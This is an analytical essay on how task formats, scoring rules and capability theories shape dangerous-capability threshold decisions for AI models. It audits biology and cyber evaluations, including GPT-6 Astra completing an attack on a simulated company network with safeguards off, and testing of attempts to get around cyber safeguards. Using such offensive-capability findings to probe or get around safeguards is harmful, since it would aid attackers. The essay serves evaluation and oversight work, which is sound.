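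According to the thesis, the older method confuses size with capability. However, the rescaled scores gave almost the same split (41% and 37%) without any information about size, so the split seems to come mostly from the rescaling. The new model also predicted scores on unseen tasks slightly better than a rival method, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The number of abilities a set of benchmarks measures evidently depends a good deal on the statistical method.

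A general factor is still useful for screening, because a model that is far behind on everything is unlikely to cross a demanding threshold in any format. But when a model is close to the threshold, the remaining 25% can determine whether it crosses.

### State a theory of capability

Anyone who uses a score assumes something about what capability is. The position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that evaluators should state that assumption, and describes five theories from the testing of people. Here is what an evaluator would look for in the chess test under each theory.

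| Theory | What the tester estimates | In the chess test |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test theory | Average performance | The share of checkmates found |
| Item response theory | A position on a scale of ability, given how hard each question is | Ability inferred from which positions the model solves |
| Cognitive diagnosis | Which separate skills the model has | Reads boards, but can't find mates |
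| Skill network | Skills that depend on other skills | Finding a mate depends on knowing how the pieces move |
| Response time | Ability together with speed or effort | Mates found, and how much reasoning they took |

The choice of theory can change the conclusion. Jo and Wilson applied the first four theories to seven small open models on eight language tasks. Average scores and item response theory generally ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model with the same accuracy on two tasks had a lower estimated ability on the one with easier questions. Of the two skill-based theories, the skill network gave markedly higher scores for social reasoning because it allows some failures to be attributed to missing world knowledge.

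Cognitive diagnosis suits picture-based questions. A question may require all of several skills, or any one of them. Finding a checkmate in a picture of a chessboard requires both reading the board and knowing chess. Suppose a model with both skills answers incorrectly 5% of the time, and a model that lacks at least one guesses correctly 25% of the time. The expected scores are then 95% and 25%, and a score near 25% doesn't show which skill is missing. A tester who assumed classical test theory would record only that the model is bad at the task.

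Averaging over formats to cancel their shifts also requires choosing how much weight each format gets. With equal weights, Opus 4.1 averages 70.3 on SEAM. If the weights instead reflected users typing nine times out of ten, its average would be 80.2.

One objection is that benchmarks are engineering tools, and a simple average is good enough for making progress. Jo and Wilson reply that engineers can work quickly and still write down their assumptions, which helps when other people reuse the scores for other purposes. Threshold decisions often reuse scores in this way. Another objection is that a test should predict real outcomes, regardless of the theory behind it. Jo and Wilson agree that outcomes are the final judge, and they see prediction and theory as complementary. For the most serious threats, though, nobody can check a test against real outcomes, so evaluators have to rely more on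 an explicit theory.

Jo and Wilson suggest recording four things on an "Evaluation Card": what a higher score means, how the tasks relate to underlying skills, which sources of variation the evaluator averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another plausible theory. For a threshold test, the third entry should list the task formats.

### Four rules for combining formats

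A tester with scores in several formats could count a model as having crossed the threshold if it crosses the line

- in any format,
- in every format,
- on average, or
- in the formats that the harm requires.

Here are the first three rules applied to the five SEAM models with the highest text scores, using hypothetical thresholds of 80% for text, 60% for images and 70% for the mean.

| Model | Text (%) | Images (%) | Mean (%) | Any format | Every format | Average |
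|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 82.7 | 57.8 | 70.3 | Crosses | – | Crosses |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.8 | 54.5 | 67.7 | Crosses | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 80.4 | 63.2 | 71.8 | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 65.3 | 72.0 | Crosses | – | Crosses |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3 | 59.1 | 66.7 | – | – | – |

Four models cross the threshold if one format is enough, three cross if the scores are averaged, and only GPT-5 crosses if both formats are required. Under the fourth rule, the result depends on the threat. If the user would type the problem, the three models above 80% on text cross. If the model has to work from images that nobody can convert to text, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini cross.

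Some of these verdicts are uncertain. GPT-5 is the only model that crosses the line in every format, but it is above the text line by only 0.4 points, less than its standard error of 0.7, so it might not cross with a new set of questions. Opus 4.1 crosses on average by only about a quarter of a point.

A developer who saw five models' scores before choosing among four rules for combining formats could often find a rule that gave the preferred answer. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends agreeing on thresholds when designing a test, because disputes at the final assessment do more damage. Developers should settle the rule for combining formats at the same time.

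Each format also needs its own line, because a single line at 70% would put all five models over on text and none over on images. Subtracting the average gap between formats from the text line is an unreliable way to set the image line, because the result depends on which models are averaged. With a text line of 80%, the ten proprietary models' average gap of 16.6 points gives an image line of 63.4%, just above GPT-5's score of 63.2%. The top five models' average gap of 19.4 points gives 60.6%, just below GPT-5's score. A better approach is to have experts in the field answer the questions in both formats and base each line on their scores.

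### Why a safety threshold favours any relevant format

If the threshold concerns a dangerous ability, a tester should normally count a model as crossing it if the model does so in any format a realistic user could use. A sound demonstration in one format shows that the model can do the task, even if it fails in another. Attackers can also try different formats and keep using one that works.

Under the other rules, a low score in one format can more easily hide a high score in another. Suppose a developer adds a third format to the SEAM test, and Opus 4.1 scores 40% in it. The model's mean drops from 70.3% to 60.2% and no longer crosses the line, although its ability with text is unchanged. Under the every-format rule, one badly built format would be enough to keep any model from crossing the line.

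The rule has drawbacks. As Gekker and colleagues note, missing a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with serious consequences, but an overly strict test restricts useful models and may lose evaluators the trust they need when a real danger appears. Missing a capability is usually the worse mistake when the potential harm is catastrophic, but the direction of the error matters less when a threshold triggers only modest safeguards.

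A format that exists only in the test, such as multiple choice, does not count as relevant, although a high score on it is a good reason to run a more realistic test. If the harm requires several abilities together, the model must have all of them in formats that the same user could combine.

### The best score is partly luck

The strongest statistical objection to using the highest of several scores is that it tends to be too high. Suppose a model's true success rate is 70% in all ten formats, and each format is tested on 100 positions. The scores will scatter around 70 with a standard error of 4.6 points, and the best of the ten will usually be well above 70. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the average excess is as follows.

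| Number of equally good formats | Excess in standard errors | Excess with 100 questions (points) | Excess with 3,200 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 | 1.2 |

With the line at 75%, this model would have about an 83% chance of crossing it in at least one of the ten formats. Real formats usually share the same underlying problems, so their scores are partly correlated. This makes the bias smaller, but still large enough to matter with 100 questions.

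As in elicitation, the remedy is to retest the winning format on fresh items while keeping the any-format rule. A format that won by luck has about a 16% chance of reaching 75% on 100 fresh positions, so the retest cuts the chance of a false alarm from 83% to about 14%.

Retesting can also wrongly place a model below the line. A model whose true rate in its best format is 76% would score below a 75% line on 100 fresh positions more than a third of the time. For a rule-out test, the tester should therefore require a fresh score at least two standard errors below the line, which here means 65% or lower. If two or three formats scored close together in the first stage, all of them should go on to the second, because the top scorer may not be the best format.

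*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed between repeated evaluations, and that ranking prompts by a lower confidence bound (the score minus a margin for uncertainty) helped. This matters mainly when some formats are noisier than others. If all ten formats have the same number of questions and similar scores, the margin is about the same for each and the order barely changes.

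A developer who wants a low score can exploit the same luck by reporting the format with the lowest score. Messing (2026) argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that AI-judged tests are easier to game when nobody averages over the choice of judge and prompt wording. A design that averaged over both cut the possible range of gaming by about 43%. This kind of averaging is compatible with the any-format rule. Judges and minor wordings are incidental, so it makes sense to average over them within a format, but an attacker can exploit a difference between formats, such as typing a position or photographing it.

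### Count only problems solved in every version

Some researchers want instead to give credit only for problems that a model solves in every version. *ComplexityWorld* (Pan, Li and Tang, 2026) presents the same 60 planning problems in three visual forms. A map-colouring problem, for example, appears as territories with borders, as a network and as a board showing which regions touch.

| System | Form A (%) | Form B (%) | Form C (%) | All three (%) |
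|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 56.7 | 60.0 | 95.0 | 41.7 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 38.3 | 33.3 | 63.3 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol with the Codex agent software | 96.7 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 91.7 |

Counting a problem as solved only when the model solves it in every format is stricter than requiring the model to cross the line in every format. Qwen crosses a 50% line in each of the three formats, but it solves only 41.7% of the problems in all three. If solving a problem in any one format were enough, Qwen would score at least 95%. The difference of at least 53 points comes entirely from the scoring rule. Pan and colleagues changed the layout, icons and wording together, so the study doesn't show which of these changes made problems harder for Qwen.

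In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) count a model as competent only if it succeeds on every version of a problem. In their test, the model reads statements about a queue of people, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and must decide whether one person is in front of another. An equivalent version uses wording such as "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffles the statements. With 1,024 people in the queue, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original questions right, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of the pairs with usable answers.

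That drop doesn't by itself show that rewording caused the failures. GPT-4.1 averaged 73.1% across the two versions of those pairs, so if its mistakes had been independent, it would have got both right about 53% of the time, which is close to the actual 56.8%. For this reason, Jiang and Zhai report a chance-corrected measure of consistency, on which 1 would be perfect. GPT-4.1 scored 0.30 at this length.

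Their clearest evidence of a format effect comes from changing the vocabulary. When "front" and "behind" became "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original questions fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, averaged over all lengths, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. The two models' ranking reversed even though the underlying problems were the same.

All-version scoring is a good measure of reliability, which a hospital or an airline would want to know about. It is too strict for measuring a dangerous ability, because an attacker needs only one version to work. It does suit safeguards, which may work on text and fail on pictures. A tester should count a request as blocked only if the safeguards stop it in every version.

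### From several tests to a capability level

A single percentage also depends on how hard the questions are. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a way to report a level of difficulty instead. Irregular is a company that tests AI models for security risks. The method goes roughly like this:

1. Sort the tasks into difficulty levels and run each task several times.
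2. Calculate the success rate at each level, which normally falls as the tasks get harder.
3. Choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and find the difficulty at which the model's curve crosses it. That difficulty is the model's capability level.

Here is an invented example with chess problems that take one to five moves to reach checkmate.

| Moves to checkmate | Strings (%) | Pictures (%) |
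|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 85 |
| 2 | 80 | 55 |
| 3 | 45 | 14 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |

If the model's level is the hardest problem it solves at least 10% of the time, that level is four moves on strings and three on pictures. If the required success rate is 50%, the level is two moves in both formats, and the format effect seems to disappear. So the required rate should depend on the consequences of failure for the user. Someone who can check the answers and try again may accept 10%, since 22 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. An attacker who gets only one attempt needs a much higher rate.

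Reporting levels doesn't remove the need for separate tests. Gekker and colleagues say that each kind of input and output will probably need some evaluations of its own. They also recommend overlapping tests, so that one lucky or unlucky result doesn't determine the conclusion.

Irregular then compares the model's capability levels with what the threat requires. A threat can usually come about in more than one way, each requiring its own combination of capabilities. The model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of any one combination. For example, the ability to write deceptive emails is not enough for an autonomous attack on a large company's network, but it is much more worrying in a model that also has basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between machines.

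These combinations should specify the format of each task. Suppose one route requires a model to read a screenshot of a control panel and then write a working command. If the tester chose the best format for each ability separately, they might combine a high score for reading typed descriptions with a high score for writing commands, even though that route includes nobody to type the description. The tester should use the screenshot score for that route, and the text score for any route in which a person or another program can convert the screen into text.

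## Check a published threshold decision

Outsiders usually see a threshold decision as a few sentences in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks. To check the decision, a reader has to identify the tests it was based on and ask whether a different task format could have changed the outcome.

The biological case is Anthropic's judgement that its recent Claude models fall short of its threshold for new kinds of weapon. The cyber case is OpenAI's judgement that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical threshold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested that model on a simulated company network. OpenAI's decision could rest on a single success in a realistic test, but Anthropic has to argue that its models lack an ability.

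### Anthropic's verdicts on biology

Anthropic calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for new ones CB-2. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion in September, with some uncertainty about CB-2. That month, Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

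Task format matters little to the CB-1 verdicts. Anthropic already assumes the ability is there and applies safeguards, so those verdicts don't depend on a low score. The CB-2 verdicts are the ones to check.

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than the earlier Mythos 5, and therefore kept the protections it had used for Claude Opus 4.8. A different task format could reverse the two models' ranking and undermine this comparison, so an auditor should ask for both models' scores in every format.

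Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. One set of ability tests can cover both, but each needs its own safeguard tests.

Anthropic's May 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered a wide range of formats, including most of the kinds of test an auditor would want. The right-hand column of the table contains a reviewer's questions, which are not part of the card.

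| Format | Tests in the 2025 card | What a low score would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Weapons knowledge; LAB-Bench, a set of questions on laboratory research | Could the model help more over a long conversation, or with tools? |
| Questions with images | Virology troubleshooting | Did the model misread the image or lack the knowledge? |
| Long tasks | Virology tasks with extended answers | Which step failed, and could a user have fixed it? |
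| Computer tasks | Short problems in computational biology; a DNA-screening test | Did the tools or the harness hold the model back? |
| Human trials | People attempt a task with or without the model | Did they know how to get good help from it? |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists probe the model freely | Would other specialists have got further? |

Each test also needs a cutoff score and a stated role, because the same score can mean "investigate further" in one part of a card and "below the threshold" in another. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic concluded it could not rule out the ability of concern, and released the model under stronger safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.1, a few months later, Anthropic labelled one group of biological tests "rule-out evaluations" for the next safety level and kept a separate group for the level already in force. An auditor should concentrate on the first group,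 because a format that hides an ability does the most harm there.

### The Virology Capabilities Test without its images

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks about practical laboratory problems in virology. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. Many of the questions need an image, so the test is a natural place to look for a format effect.

Reflection, an American developer of open models, used the test in November 2026 to assess its first model, Beam. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the July version of the test has 279 questions. Reflection ran only the 107 text-only questions and left out the 172 that require images. Beam got 52% right, compared with 21.1% for experts on the same subset. Reflection warns that this result doesn't describe performance on the whole test.

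Running the other 172 questions would fill the gap but wouldn't isolate the effect of images, because those questions pose different problems. Isolating it would require matched versions of the image questions, with an expert's written description in place of each image.

The answer format is also unusual, because each question lists four to ten statements and the model has to select all the correct ones and no others. Blind guessing rarely works, since there are 15 ways to select at least one of four statements and 1,023 ways to select at least one of ten. A score of 21% is therefore far above chance, though it would be below chance on an ordinary four-option test.

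This rule also stretches differences between test-takers. Suppose every question had six statements, and someone judged each statement correctly with the same independent probability *p*. The chance of getting the whole question right would be

*p*⁶

A score of 21.1% then corresponds to *p* ≈ 0.77, and 52% to *p* ≈ 0.90. The experts and Beam would differ by 13 percentage points on single statements and by 31 on the test. Both figures are correct, but a developer who sets a cutoff at "twice the expert score" is relying heavily on the scoring rule.

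A formatting fault nearly distorted the scores too. The evaluation software prompted models to reply with the word "ANSWER" and a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, so the software treated their clear answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before scoring for all models. An auditor should look for a note about this kind of fault, because its absence may mean nobody read the raw answers.

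Refusals are a harder problem. On VCT and two similar tests, Reflection scored refusals as wrong answers and didn't count them separately. Reflection did count them on a fourth test, where Beam refused 4.9% of the time, the second-highest rate of the 13 models. Leaving out refusals moved Beam from eighth place to sixth on that test. Anyone can download Beam and train it to refuse less, so its scores on the other three tests may slightly understate what it could do for a determined user.

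### The ranking follows the subject more than the format

Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models on four sets of biology questions, all of them text only.

| Test | Answer format | Questions | Expert reference (%) | Beam (%) | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | Select all correct statements | 200 | 33 | 48.5 | 8th |
| Advanced biology (WCB) | Free answer, marked by three AI models | 96 | 14 | 37.9 | 8th |
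| Virology (VCT, text part) | Select all correct statements | 107 | 21.1 | 52.0 | Joint 3rd |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | Select all correct statements | 100 | 31 | 61.0 | 1st |

Beam's rank varies from first to eighth, more likely because the tests cover different subjects than because they use different answer formats. Beam ranked higher on viruses and pathogens than on general biology. Its rank stayed the same when the format changed from selecting statements to writing free answers, but moved by seven places between two tests with the same format.

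Many of the differences are also too small to trust. Kimi K3 led Beam by about 11 points on molecular biology, a little over twice the standard error of that difference. On virology it trailed Beam by 1.6 points, only about a quarter of the standard error, so the two models were effectively tied.

Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited". Under its framework, this means the model doesn't materially change the balance between attack and defence or add to the threat, compared with similar open models. A high absolute score therefore doesn't count against Beam if those models score about as high. On human pathogens, Beam scored only 0.3 points higher than GLM-5.2.

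That reasoning fits Reflection's definition. But if each developer compares its model only with those already available, a series of small improvements could take all the models past a dangerous level without any single release appearing to matter. All 13 models beat the expert reference on human pathogens, with scores from 48.3% to 61%.

These results also show that written question sets can now contribute little to a rule-out. Ordinary open models score well above experts on these sets, so the scores can't support a claim that a model lacks expert knowledge. A high score also proves little about CB-2, which concerns replacing a world-leading specialist, because answering questions about known methods is different from inventing a new one. The verdict has to be based on longer research tasks and on work with human experts.

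### Two trials with novices

Two trials published in February 2026 tested people instead of models alone, and got very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written and coding problems in biology, with either AI models or only the ordinary internet. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 5% accuracy is odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or about 18% accuracy.

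In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without mid-2025 AI models. AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

The participants in the laboratory trial were beginners. On a 30-point experience scale, the two groups averaged 4.3 and 4.6. Most of those points came from pipetting, and both groups averaged only 0.4 out of 6 on growing cells. The groups were too similar for starting experience to explain the result.

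It is tempting to conclude that AI helps with questions but not with real work. However, the trials differ in much more than format:

- **What people had to do.** Laboratory work needs steady hands, timing and attention to things that a beginner may not notice. A correct answer on a screen needs none of these.
- **What counted as success.** One trial scored answers and code, while the other scored completed physical work. Partial understanding can earn marks on a question and still leave an experiment unfinished.
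- **What the model could observe.** A written question supplies the relevant facts. At a laboratory bench, the novice has to decide what to type or photograph.
- **How much room there was to improve.** Help is easier to detect when people would otherwise fail almost every time and the model knows the answer.

The computer-based trial suggests that task format can affect results. AI help made no clear difference on long-form virology tasks, where people with AI scored 0.534 and people without it scored 0.582. On one of the coding tasks, the scores were 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. The long virology tasks were also done on a computer, so the need for manual skill can't be the only reason the benefit of AI sometimes disappears. However, these tasks weren't matched to the short questions, and the group without AI already did fairly well on them, which left less room for improvement.

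"No significant difference" is also a weaker finding than "no difference". Suppose Hong and colleagues' two groups had roughly 76 people each. If AI doubled the completion rate from 30% to 60%, the gap would be nearly four standard errors, and the trial would almost certainly detect it. If AI doubled the rate from 5% to 10%, the gap would be only about 1.2 standard errors, and the trial would probably miss it. An auditor who wants to use a trial as evidence against a large effect should therefore check the confidence interval, which gives the range of effects consistent with the data.

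The laboratory trial is still the closest of these formats to the harm that CB-1 describes, and it is good evidence that high scores on written questions exaggerated how much mid-2025 models could help novices. It can't show that a model released in late 2026 falls below the CB-1 threshold, and it provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns trained specialists.

### Isolated exercises, long scenarios and a full network

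A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, at High, one level below Critical.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular describes giving both models three kinds of test, none of them a quiz. AISI then ran both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy.

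| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated exercises: attacking a network | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated exercises: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated exercises: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Zero Energy, a full network | No successes | Success in every completed run |

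Astra ranks first in every row, but its lead grows from 1 point on the small, isolated exercises to the largest possible gap on the full network. A tester who used only those exercises would have seen two strong models and might have concluded that Astra was a modest improvement.

Simple arithmetic explains part of this. If an attack has 32 steps and the model must succeed at each one on its first try, a 94% success rate per step gives

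0.94³² ≈ 14%

for the whole attack, while 99% per step gives about 72%. Five points on the isolated steps become 58 points on the full task. Real models can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others, so this is only an illustration. It does show why a high score on short exercises is a poor basis for ruling out success on a long one.

### The order can depend on how successes are counted

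Astra had a higher average success rate than Sol, but the ranking reverses by number of exercises solved at least once. Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 of its 22 isolated exercises. Sol had solved all 22, according to Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

Both can be true. Astra succeeded every time at network attacks and at exploiting flaws, so the two exercises it never solved must have tested avoiding detection. It may have scored 52% there by nearly always solving some exercises and never solving two, while Sol may have scored 51% by solving all of them some of the time. An attacker who can keep trying would then find Sol more useful for avoiding detection.

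The evidence for this reversal is weak because it spans two reports, and the number of attempts may have changed between them. Irregular's other two test suites did change. The set of real systems grew from 197 challenges to 226, and the set of long scenarios shrank from 11 to 10.

Irregular's difficulty labels are a separate problem, because success rates did not fall steadily as the labelled difficulty rose. On real systems, Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any in the top category, "elite". If a tester defined a model's level as the hardest category in which it solves at least 10% of challenges, both models would be at "hard", even though Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges. Before relying on such a level, an auditor should check that the tasks in higher categories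 are harder.

An earlier pair of models came closer to switching ranks between formats. According to gentic.news, AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert-level isolated tasks and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, but Mythos completed a full simulated network in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports three successes for GPT-5.5 as well, which would make the network results a tie. The same article reports six successes for a newer version of Mythos Preview, so an auditor also has to check which version of a model took each test.

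### How much the full network proves

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a more demanding test than the institute's earlier ones. Designers of such exercises often plant a weakness for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no planted weakness and that its designers had the network's security reviewed. A model therefore can't succeed by guessing what its designers had in mind.

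In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the newer of the two Astra models succeeded in all 12 runs. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would do that less than 5% of the time. The result is ample evidence for a threshold about ability, though it doesn't prove that the model always succeeds.

The test conditions are more questionable than the number of runs. The network had no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Both made the attack easier. AISI still judges that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating.

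Irregular's conclusion sounds less severe. Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In one case it describes, the testers had switched off a protective layer that an ordinary browser would have.

These findings are compatible because they concern different ways of meeting the threshold. Irregular's tests on real systems mostly concern the first way, through flaws in many well-protected products. AISI's network concerns the second, a complete attack on a protected target. A developer who used only tests like Irregular's could have reasonably argued for rating Astra below Critical. This is the clearest example in either case of a verdict that could depend on the choice of test, though the tests differ in their tasks as well as their format.

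AISI tested with the safeguards off, so its result also doesn't measure how the released product behaves. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. A reviewer of the release decision would want that rate broken down by request format.

### Audit questions for both cases

1. **Which formats did the developer try, and which are missing?** Anthropic's 2025 card included images, long tasks and human trials. For a newer model, the auditor should make the same list and look for formats that have disappeared. Reflection's question tests had no images and no tools. That may be reasonable if a model accepts only text, but a user could still have another model describe a photograph. In cyber, the main gap is a defender who responds. In July, AISI noted that its simulated networks lacked active defenders, defensive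 tools and any penalty for setting off alarms. Adding them would change the task itself, because a model that makes a lot of noise could do well on a silent network and badly on a watched one.

2. **Did a low score in one format rule out danger?** Anthropic's CB-2 verdicts are rule-outs, so every important low score behind them needs an explanation of why the model failed and evidence that better tools or another presentation wouldn't have helped. OpenAI didn't use a low score to clear Astra. The rule-out in the cyber case is the older High rating for Sol. Sol's failure on Zero Energy supports that rating, and the extra starting access makes the failure more convincing, if Sol had it too. But Sol had solved 7 of 11 long scenarios at least once, so it was not far from this kind of work. An auditor should ask how far it got on the full network and whether it stopped because of a lack of skill,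 a tool error or a limit on computation.

3. **Did the people in the human baseline face the same format?** The VCT experts' 21.1% comes from the same text-only questions that the models answered, which makes it a fair reference for the text score and no reference at all for images. On molecular biology and human pathogens, experts answered only questions matched to their own specialities, while the models answered all of them. The models' lead is more impressive for that reason. The laboratory trial has the best baseline, since the comparison group did the same work under the same conditions. Cyber baselines are looser. For The Last Ones, its earlier and easier network, AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps. That is a helpful indication of difficulty, but it doesn't give the share of experts who would succeed.

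4. **Could another format change the verdict?** For VCT, a reader can work out the limits. Beam's 52% on 107 questions is about 56 correct answers. If it got all 172 image questions wrong, its score on the full test would be 20%, and if it got them all right, 82%. A score line anywhere between those figures would leave the result open. Reflection's verdict is less exposed, because it would change only if Beam turned out to be well ahead of other open models. Anthropic's CB-2 verdict could change if a realistic format, such as raw laboratory data together with analysis software, brought out expert-level work that written problems had missed. The uncertainty it admitted about Mythos 5.1 is a reason to try such a format before the next release. OpenAI's verdict is harder to overturn. A poor score on a quiz or an isolated exercise wouldn't cancel a sound success on a full network. The setup error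 might, so the most useful extra test would be to run Zero Energy again with the intended starting access, and then with defenders.
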